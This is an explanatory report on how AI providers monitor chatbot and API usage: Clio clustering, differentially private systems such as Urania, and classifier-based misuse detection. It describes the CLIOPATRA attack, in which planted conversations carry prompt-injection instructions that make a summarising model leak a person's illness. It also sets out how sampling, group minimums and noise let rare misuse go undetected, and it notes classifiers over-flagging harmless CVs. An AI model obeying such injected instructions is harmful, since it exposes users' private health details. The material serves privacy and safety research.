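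The outside researchers chose the questions, and Claude read the conversations and sorted them into categories. The researchers received only the categories and percentages, so they could not check the sorting against the conversations. They could test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compare those results with the text. But WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

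According to Anthropic's appendix to the report, the pilot included no data from API customers or from the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff. None of the three studies could therefore have covered third-party products built on the API, such as talking toys or customer-service bots.

An independent check on API statistics would not need many readers. To verify the claim that a human was involved in 73 per cent of tool calls, an auditor could read about 840 randomly chosen calls and estimate the share to within 3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence (1.96² × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.03² ≈ 841). Rare events take more work. Estimating the 0.8 per cent share of irreversible actions to within 0.2 points would take about 7,600 calls, which a small team could still read. Getting permission would be harder, because the text belongs to business customers whose contracts may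 forbid sharing it, and the auditor would need the customers' consent before the provider deleted the text.

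## Grouping conversations by topic without reading them

In conversation clustering, a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only a description of each group and its size. Because the topics emerge from the conversations, this method can find uses that nobody expected. A company that counts conversations by topic usually has to choose the topics first, so it can miss such uses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the clustering system that Anthropic built and has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

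### From a conversation to a labelled group

Suppose a six-year-old named Mia tells the toy bear that she lives in Dayton and asks why the moon follows the car. Twenty minutes later she asks where people keep matches, and the bear suggests a kitchen drawer. Tamkin and colleagues published no results from products like the bear, but the steps of their method would be the same.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Analysts can draw conversations at random, or draw the model's answers at random and keep one per conversation, which favours long conversations. They can also narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics.

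A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) then answers one or more questions about each conversation, including "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer must be at most two sentences long and contain no names, places or other proper nouns. For example, the model might write that the user asked why the moon seems to follow a moving car and where people keep matches. That answer leaves out Mia's name and town because they are proper nouns, and her age because the question was about the request. Any brand name in the bear's system prompt would be left out too.

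Next, another program turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, even when they share few words.

An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, where k is a number that the analysts choose. It starts with k centre points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible, where x is an embedding and c(x) is the centre of its group:

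Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Imagine an embedding had only two numbers, one for astronomy and one for household objects. (Real embeddings have no such labels.) A group of questions about the sky has its centre at (9, 1), and a group about finding things at home has its centre at (1, 9). If Mia's summary is at (6, 4), its squared distance from the first centre is 3² + 3² = 18, and from the second it is 5² + 5² = 50. Each summary can belong to only one group, so Mia's joins the questions about the sky, whose centre is closer.

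Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. The account minimum matters more for third-party products, because all the children who talk to the bear reach the provider through one account, the toy maker's. Unless the provider counted the toy maker's end users separately, Clio would drop a group made up entirely of the bear's conversations, even if it held 10,000 of them.

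A larger model names and describes each remaining group. It reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so the name can reflect what sets the group apart. Mia's group might get the name "Explain astronomy questions in simple language". An auditing model then scores the description for privacy, from 1 if it identifies an individual to 5 if it identifies nobody. Clio removes groups whose descriptions contain private details.

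A large run can produce thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It collects similar groups into neighbourhoods of about 40 and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. After merging duplicate categories, the model assigns each group to the best fit and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until there are few enough top-level categories to browse. An analyst might find Mia's group under "Explain scientific concepts" and would see nothing on the screen about matches.

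To find the matches, the analyst would have to ask a different question. Clio can have a model score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, but a single bad conversation barely changes a group's average. If Mia's conversation scored 4 and the other 399 in her group scored 1, the average would be about 1.01. It would probably work better to narrow the sample first, for example to conversations in which the user seems to be a young child, and then group only those.

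### How accurate the groups are

To test the whole process on conversations whose topics they already knew, Tamkin and colleagues listed 20 broad topics and had a version of Claude generate narrower topics and chats within each, in 15 languages. Clio grouped the resulting 19,476 chats without using the list, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It put 94 per cent of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent in Georgian to 95.4 per cent in English.

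Accuracy fell to 84 per cent on another 19,488 invented chats about 18 harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, which matter most for monitoring. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented chats worse, and partly to overlap between the topics.

Both tests measure how well Clio sorts chats into a few broad topics, with about a thousand chats in each. Such sorting is easier than noticing a rare, unexpected use, and invented chats are probably tidier than real ones.

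The researchers also checked the individual steps on real conversations. Of 200 summaries, 96 per cent were accurate. The main error was omitting some requests from long conversations about several topics, though the summaries usually kept the more harmful ones. Mia's question about matches would therefore have a fair chance of appearing in the summary, but it would be lost when the model named the group. Reviewers also checked 5,904 placements of conversations across 183 groups and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

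In later guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that these accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, not to questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which the 2024 tests did not validate. Anthropic also estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one group. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so the size of a group is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using the groups to learn what each category contains.

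### What a run costs

At 2024 prices, Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. The summaries account for $45 of that. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, 300 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens per summary:

- Input: 100,000 × 1,300 = 130 million tokens, at $0.25 per million = $32.50
- Output: 100,000 × 100 = 10 million tokens, at $1.25 per million = $12.50

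Naming 1,000 groups adds $3.75 to the cost, and arranging them in a hierarchy adds 6 cents. A person spending one minute on each conversation would need about 1,670 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work.

Longer conversations cost more to process. If hour-long sessions with a toy averaged 10,000 tokens, 100,000 of them would cost about $274, still trivial for a large provider. The estimate excludes the engineers who maintain the system and the staff who follow up on its findings, who almost certainly cost far more than the computing.

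### A separate version for catching abuse

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of the system, whose results only a few authorised staff can view. When a group looks suspicious, designated safety staff can read the conversations in it that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic does not automatically suspend accounts based on a group alone.

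Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse that the safety version revealed among Claude.ai users. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce search spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed these accounts for coordinating, since it generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation.

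In the remaining case, several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. This case is the most directly relevant to third-party products because a reseller's customers can build products the provider doesn't know about.

Checking requests individually would have been unlikely to find the search spam. Searching for repeated text would also have missed several of these operations because of their formats, whereas Clio grouped them by meaning.

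Anthropic also runs the safety version when it expects trouble but doesn't know what kind. It did so after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts Anthropic removed, how long the operations had been running, or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent. The cases show that the method can find coordinated abuse, but they can't be used to estimate how long detection takes or what share of the groups it flags are abusive.

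Rare misuse can go undetected even when the size limits are turned off. In the run used for the cost estimate, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 groups, so the average group has 100. A fraud scheme with five conversations in the sample would probably end up in a larger group about business emails. The scheme would need to make up 0.1 per cent of all conversations to fill an average group, which is a lot for one scheme at a large provider. Anthropic does not publish the number of groups it uses, because abusers could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

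### Finding the mistakes of safety classifiers

Anthropic also has classifiers that flag individual harmful conversations, and Clio can help find their mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each one from 1 to 5 for concern. For each group, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

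The groups where the two measures disagreed are more useful than the overall figure. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because the many personal details in them resemble attempts to track someone. They also flagged programming questions that involved security or networking, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The model may still have refused the requests that the classifiers missed.

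For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern scores as correct. That is a generous assumption, though the scores agreed well with human ratings of 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84). If the scoring model and the classifiers miss the same things, the comparison will not reveal it. Averages over groups also tend to correlate more strongly than individual cases, so the two measures probably agree less well on single conversations.

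A classifier that wrongly flags CVs could make the developer of a recruitment product look like a persistent offender, because the product sends CVs all day, whereas an ordinary user might ask for help with one once a year. A provider that examined the topic groups might notice this pattern before suspending the developer's account.

### How much of the API the groups cover

All the results in the 2024 paper come from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, excluding Team and Enterprise accounts and all API traffic. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on a subset of the traffic from developers who buy API access from it directly, except for certain accounts such as trusted organisations with zero data retention. The paper reports no results from those runs, so it gives no example of Clio finding a harmful product built on the API, which is the case most relevant to this report.

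Anthropic has since published some topic groups from API traffic. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, it randomly sampled a million API records from August 2025, from customers who accounted for roughly half of its direct API use. The 15 largest groups made up about half of the traffic. They included debugging the front-end code of web applications (6.0 per cent), producing marketing and journalistic content (4.7 per cent) and processing business and recruitment data (1.9 per cent). For the next edition, Anthropic (2026) similarly asked Claude questions about API records from November 2025.

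These groups describe tasks rather than products. The label "Process and evaluate professional business and recruitment data" could cover a lawful hiring tool, a program that harvests personal details, or both, and it does not show how many developers are involved. Each record contains one request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so a slow drift from *Peppa Pig* to sex might not be visible in any single record. Toys, companions and customer service do not appear in any of the 15 labels, but this may only be because such products produce a small share of requests.

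### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In the 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, which used the same tool. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

Work began in February, and Anthropic's staff helped each group put its questions into a form the tool could handle. Anthropic ran the final versions after trial runs on WildChat and a legal and privacy review. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai chats, while METR studied Claude Code sessions from before and after a new model's release. All the data came from Free, Pro and Max accounts, so the pilot had the same gap as the 2024 paper.

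The studies looked at how people work with Claude. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but Anthropic chose three research teams it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and had the final say over which results to hand over. Its staff first read the descriptions of all the conversation groups and redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, not counting the Oxford question, which they removed entirely.

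In the results on misuse, Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but shared most descriptions of what they were trying to do. This was sensible, although researchers studying misuse would have to trust Anthropic about what it left out. Anthropic briefly explained each redaction and later published the results the groups had received. It also asked the groups for some corrections to their descriptions of its method, but their conclusions remained their own.

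Badly worded questions were a harder problem. Anthropic's own researchers refine a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. A question that had worked on WildChat could produce misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and nobody could check the categories against the conversations.

In an example from Anthropic's guidance, Claude is asked for the user's attitude towards running. It will find an answer for every conversation, and may decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. A question about what went wrong in each conversation has the same flaw if Claude can't answer "nothing". Every conversation then ends up in a group that describes a problem, even if most of them went well. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing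 notable" option, or to pick out the relevant conversations with a classifier before grouping them.

Group names can also make conversations sound more harmful than they are. Anthropic's instructions to the model slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, because the company prefers false alarms to missed harms, so the model can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a provider found a group called "Give children unsafe advice", it would have to read some of the conversations before blaming a toy maker.

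When the results showed violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated data to its safety team. Independent research can therefore produce leads for enforcement, but so far only about consumer accounts. Anthropic found the program slow and expensive to run as a pilot and has not yet decided whether it can expand it.

### Similar systems at other companies

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable process on 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, Gemini models summarised each interaction, and a clustering tool grouped the summaries. The researchers then matched the groups to official lists of occupations, work tasks and household activities. They dropped every group with fewer than ten users.

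The study's sample includes unpaid requests to the Gemini API but no paid ones, because the researchers did not have access to the content of paid requests. Companies that sell finished products usually pay for API access, so the study probably misses most commercial products. For paid requests, the researchers had only counts by country, which show where the developer's server is, not where the end users are.

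Google also has a clustering system with a formal privacy guarantee, introduced in *Urania* (2025). *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, and obtained roughly 800 groups. The researchers kept only conversations that clearly fitted one of five categories, such as marketing or education. In the recreational category, they kept only groups that matched known social media trends. This filtering made comparisons cleaner, but it would probably have discarded conversations showing an unexpected kind of misuse.

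Other companies publish totals without forming new groups from the text. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed personal details and classifiers labelled the conversations. The researchers analysed only the labels and simple measurements, and each figure they report covers more than 200 users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives regularly updated topic shares for individually managed ChatGPT accounts, excluding enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex.

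| Study or system | Conversations covered | API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, published results | Claude.ai, Free and Pro accounts | None |
| Anthropic's safety runs | Claude.ai and part of the direct API | Some, results unpublished |
| Anthropic's API sample, August 2025 | One million API records | Customers with about half of direct use |
| Stanford, Oxford and METR pilot | Claude.ai and Claude Code, consumer accounts | None |
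| Iscenko and colleagues | Gemini app, Google AI Mode and Gemini API | Text of unpaid requests only |
| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | Gemini conversations about images | None |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Bing Copilot | None |
| OpenAI's Signals data for individuals | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | None |

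## How well conversation grouping protects privacy, and what the protection hides

A description of a group of conversations can still identify someone. Anthropic's Clio guards against this with summaries that omit names, a minimum group size and a model that checks the descriptions. Any of these can fail, and the design relies on them rarely failing together. Google's Urania adds random noise, which mathematically limits how much one conversation can change what the company publishes. Both designs also hide rare uses, including new kinds of misuse when they first appear.

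### Where practical safeguards fail

Descriptions that quote people are the riskiest. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations, and described each group by quoting examples from it. Planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like a contact detail. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The masking program had patterns that matched the planted strings, so the test can't show how well masking works on details nobody anticipated, such as a rare illness.

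Clio doesn't quote conversations, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that health details can still get through its safeguards. The paper assumes an attacker who wants to learn a particular person's illness and who knows that person's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend might. The attacker also has a list of diseases the person could have, and knows which models the system uses and the size below which it drops a group. The attacker can open accounts and read the published descriptions.

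The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so the software groups them together. The planted text also contains hidden instructions (prompt injection) that lead the model describing the group to mention the illness. Because the attacker wrote nearly all the other conversations in the group, the minimum group size does not protect the target.

The researchers attacked local copies of Anthropic's system rather than the live one. They built the copies with four families of models and mixed synthetic medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker could decline to answer when unsure. Against the copy that used Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the attacker named an illness for 65 of 100 targets, 64 of them correctly. Against the copy that used Claude, the attacker named only 17, all correctly. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone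 would have been right about four of those 17.

The study's headline figure of 65 per cent therefore comes from models that Anthropic's instructions were not written for. The attacker also succeeded less often as the data grew. When it knew five of a target's symptoms instead of one, it named the illness of 26 targets in 100 if the Claude copy processed 1,000 conversations, 8 if it processed 10,000, and 2 if it processed 100,000. Every answer the attacker gave was still correct. The researchers count even two certain exposures as a serious breach, because a low average does not help the people exposed.

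The tests of individual safeguards are more worrying than the headline result. The small Claude model left the disease in 49 of 100 summaries before any attack began. Clio's instructions forbid personal information and give names and phone numbers as examples, but do not mention illnesses. The auditing model then checked 163 group descriptions that had revealed a target's illness and flagged none. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that ages and common illnesses do not identify anyone. A stranger could not identify the target from those details, but someone who already knows most of the facts about the target could.

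The researchers believe similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable in principle, but they did not test any of them. OpenAI uses fixed categories, which at least leave no free text for an attacker to manipulate.

### The audit and the argument about it

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the risk and described possible fixes, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an outside audit of the data from its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London the group descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and the lab could not identify any users.

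They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or organisation. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. The change to descriptions would make third-party products harder to monitor, because distinctive wording is one of the few clues in such data to which product people were using.

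The audit assumed an outsider who works only from published material. Anthropic had separately considered whether an attacker could plant conversations, and judged this possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker would not know the study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the same group and get past human reviewers.

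The CLIOPATRA researchers replied that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before it runs. The main protection is then the difficulty of planting enough conversations, potentially millions. The CLIOPATRA researchers add that malicious groups reportedly already run operations on that scale.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because the auditors had no chance to plant anything. Anthropic's best argument is that a study samples only some conversations. If it draws one in 100, it will miss the target's conversation 99 times out of 100, whatever the attacker plants. The researchers are more convincing about secrecy, which protects less as more outsiders help design studies. Neither test covers third-party products. Descriptions of API traffic could also expose a developer's unannounced product, and Anthropic counts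 such exposure among the harms it wants to prevent.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a company publishes. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns conversations into published results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one added or removed record, and for any set of possible results E,

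Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In words, no result can become much more likely because one record is in the data. Epsilon (ε) limits the increase, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in 100,000.

Mia, the six-year-old, asked the toy bear about the moon and then about matches. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, any published result is at most 1.65 times as likely with her conversation in the data as without it (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). A reader who knows every other conversation can therefore still learn little about whether hers was included. The limit rises quickly with ε, to about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,000 at ε = 10.

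The guarantee also covers anything people or programs later compute from the protected results. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that a language model can safely write the description from these results because it never receives the conversations, so no hidden instruction can make it reveal them.

### How Urania works

*Urania* summarises conversations and turns the summaries into numbers much as Clio does, but it protects each step that combines conversations:

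- A noisy version of k-means chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
- The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small.
- A model picks at most five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
- The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the highest.
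- Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The cap of five keywords limits how far one conversation can move the counts, which determines how much noise the system needs. Mia's conversation might contribute "astronomy" and "education". If "matches" is not on the list, it can't appear in the description, however many children ask about matches.

Each protected step uses up some privacy, and the costs add up. Suppose a company publishes a group's size with ε = 1 and its keywords with ε = 1. The published size could be 2.7 times as likely with Mia's conversation as without it, and so could the keywords. Together they could be 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 7.4 times as likely, which is e². Multiplying the factors adds the exponents, so Urania's guarantee is

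ε(total) = ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

If the system also builds its keyword list from private conversations, that step adds to the total privacy loss. The number of groups doesn't affect the total, because each conversation belongs to only one group.

### What the noise does to quality

The Urania paper compares Urania with a simplified, unprotected version of Clio, written for the comparison, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. It treats the unprotected version's topics as the truth and measures how many of them Urania also found. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

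| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to about 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11 per cent, while topic coverage fell by 36 per cent. The developers suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not identify which ones from their evaluation. Even the "high privacy" setting allows a factor of 148, which would give Mia's parents only a weak assurance of privacy.

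Language models judging the descriptions preferred Urania's to the unprotected system's in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but this result deserves little weight. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model scored each description separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. The developers suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail.

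Knop and Liu's privacy test is also weak evidence. They tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100, and scored 0.58 against the unprotected system and 0.53 against Urania, where guessing would score 0.5. They interpret this as significantly stronger protection, but with 200 runs a gap that small could easily be chance.

CLIOPATRA gave Urania a harder test, with the list of possible diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent against the copies of Clio. Noise had put wrong diseases into the descriptions, so the attacker could no longer trust what they said. At ε = 50 the attacker was again always right against the Qwen version. The researchers chose such weak settings for comparison and advise against using them in practice. (One of the three also worked on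 Urania.)

Another gap in the guarantee is that it covers a single conversation, not a person. If Mia has one conversation with the bear on each of 30 days, the limit for everything she said can be 30 times as large, rising from ε = 0.1 for each conversation to ε = 3 for Mia.

### The systems that followed

Three systems from autumn 2026 are designed to lose less information. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) drop the numerical grouping, which they blame for much of Urania's information loss. Their system counts keywords across all the conversations, adds noise to the counts and releases only the keywords whose counts pass a threshold. A language model proposes topics from those keywords, the system sorts the conversations into the topics, and the process repeats within each topic. Each level of the hierarchy adds to the total ε.

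The topics matched known labels better than Urania's did, and their quality declined more gradually as privacy protection tightened. If no keyword passes the threshold, the model generates topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for a general overview. It is a hazard for monitoring, though, because a plausible list of topics could reflect that general knowledge instead of what people did with the product.

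Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed the system in *SHIP* around the questions that analysts want to answer. It sorts each conversation by several attributes, such as the task and the type of answer, and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1, an AI agent using the table answered 63 per cent of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6 per cent using Urania's output. Urania was not built to answer such questions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers may favour their own format.

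SHIP did badly at tracing how conversations move between topics. Even at ε = 10, its output contained too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones. This is a serious limitation for monitoring toys, because Kumma's worst answers came after several changes of subject.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system whose list of concepts is fixed before it processes any private text, so analysts can compare the same concept from month to month. The system can also cap each user's total contribution, which extends the privacy guarantee from one record to everything a person wrote. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and reviews, not chatbot conversations.

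A cap for each user could nearly erase a third-party product from the statistics. If the provider treats the toy maker's account as the user, the conversations of 10,000 children together count for no more than one person's.

Noise in the published results doesn't protect the raw conversations from the company that holds them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, already in production, that deals with this problem too. Devices encrypt their data and specify which processing steps they allow. Secure hardware then summarises and counts the data without letting the operator inspect it, and outsiders can verify this. The protection makes enforcement harder, because staff who see a worrying total can't open the conversations behind it.

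### Google's study of image requests

In their November 2026 study of Gemini image requests, Tucker-Ray and colleagues ran Urania with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0, far stricter than any setting in Urania's own evaluation. The published groups were still fairly specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

Random sampling helps explain how the limit can be so strict. If a study draws 1 per cent of conversations and analyses them with ε = 1, the guarantee for any conversation in the full traffic is about ε = 0.017, because that conversation probably wasn't in the sample. The groups were also large. If all 2.1 million conversations were in the 831 published groups, the average group would contain about 2,500, and the researchers dropped any group with fewer than 50.

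Nobody could check the groups or labels against the original requests, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as showing direction and rough order, not precise amounts. The system also read only text. If a user uploaded two photographs and wrote "make this look like this", the system had almost no information about the request, even if one photograph showed a classmate and the other was pornographic.

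### The price in early warning

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a week, and 2,000 of them belong to a new scheme to defraud pensioners. A 1 per cent sample would include about 20 of those 2,000. Even if the software puts all 20 in one separate group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove it. The number sampled will usually be between 11 and 29, so random variation is unlikely to bring the group up to 50.

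The scheme would have to reach about 5,000 conversations a week before its group had an even chance of appearing. If it grew by 10 per cent a week, that would take nearly ten weeks. The provider could process all 10 million conversations for roughly $5,000 a week at Clio's 2024 prices, but it would give up the privacy that sampling provides. If the scheme ran through a single developer's account, it would also stay hidden under any rule that a group must include a minimum number of accounts.

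Noise makes small patterns even harder to see. When each conversation can contribute k keywords, the noise Urania adds to each keyword count has a standard deviation of about √2 × k / ε. With five keywords and ε = 0.5, that is about 14. If "pension" appears in ten conversations, its published count could easily be −4 or 24. On a list of 200 keywords, about 35 that appear in no conversation would also get counts above ten by chance, so nobody could tell from the counts that "pension" had appeared in any.

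A word that is not yet on the list needs a higher count. With the same five keywords and ε = 0.5, and with δ set to one in 100,000, Urania's formula admits a new word only if its noisy count exceeds 102. The name of a new scam or a newly launched toy would have to come up in roughly 100 of the conversations studied before it could appear in the system's output.

A provider's own safety staff can avoid much of this loss of information, as Anthropic's do when they run Clio without the minimum group sizes. The loss mainly affects outside researchers, regulators and the public, who get only the protected version.

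Outsiders can get better results if they already know what to look for. If a provider counts the conversations that meet one yes-or-no condition, such as containing a fraudulent investment offer, the noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of only about 3, so a count of 20 is clearly distinguishable from noise. Classifier errors then become the main problem. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 adds about 100 false cases to the 20 real ones.

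## Detecting misuse in API traffic

Topic groups and yes-or-no counts can alert a provider to a new kind of misuse, but the provider has to find the accounts responsible to stop it. Providers run classifiers on requests and answers, watch how accounts behave, follow up tips from outsiders and have staff investigate the most serious cases. Automated checks can cover every request that reaches the provider directly, including those from customers with zero data retention. They work least well on developers' accounts, which may each carry thousands of people's conversations.

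### From a request to a suspected violation

Some checks happen before a customer sends anything. In October 2024, members of a North Korean hacking campaign opened four accounts with Anthropic. They used internet addresses and domains that outside researchers had linked to North Korea, and automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts. The hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

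Classifiers trained to recognise a category of content, such as malware or fraud, score each request. The provider sets the score at which the software blocks a request or flags it for review. Classifiers can also check the model's answers, which helps to separate successful misuse from failed attempts, since the model itself refuses many harmful requests.

Other evidence comes from the account, such as the payment card, the network address and the number of requests. This evidence is especially useful when several accounts share something, such as a card or an unusual prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes an approach that focuses on patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of single exchanges.

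Staff also search for misuse without waiting for an alert, which security teams call threat hunting. Anthropic used it to find a Chinese group that had relied on Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Staff can also use a detail from one case to search for others. FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*, a post on a fraud blog, describes how OpenAI's researchers noticed two company names recurring in ChatGPT conversations. Both companies were known for task scams, which offer victims fake online jobs. The researchers looked at other conversations that mentioned the names and found scammers using ChatGPT to answer their victims.

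One flagged request can lead investigators to a whole product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Staff noticed that the work was to take place at a military institute and looked further. They found a third-party platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. The platform normally used a service with zero data retention, so investigators had little stored text to examine. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days.

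### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else:

- True flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False flags: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- Precision: 950 / (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 flags in 100 are therefore wrong, even though the classifier classifies 99.9 per cent of all requests correctly. Reviewing the flagged requests at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours. If the 100 million requests were one day's traffic, the provider would need about 210 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading requests from people who had broken no rule.

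Catching more violations would hardly improve precision, because even a perfect catch rate would add only 50 true flags. Lowering the false-flag rate would improve it far more. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

A provider can also run a slower, more expensive check on whatever the first classifier flags. If the second check keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, 855 true and about 1,000 false flags remain, and precision rises to 46 per cent. This estimate is probably optimistic, since text that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another.

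Grouping flags by account can help even more. Suppose the requests come from 100,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and 20 of them commit all the violations, 50 each. An innocent account gets one false flag on average, while a guilty one gets about 48 flags. If staff review only accounts with ten or more flags, they will see all 20 guilty accounts and almost certainly no innocent ones.

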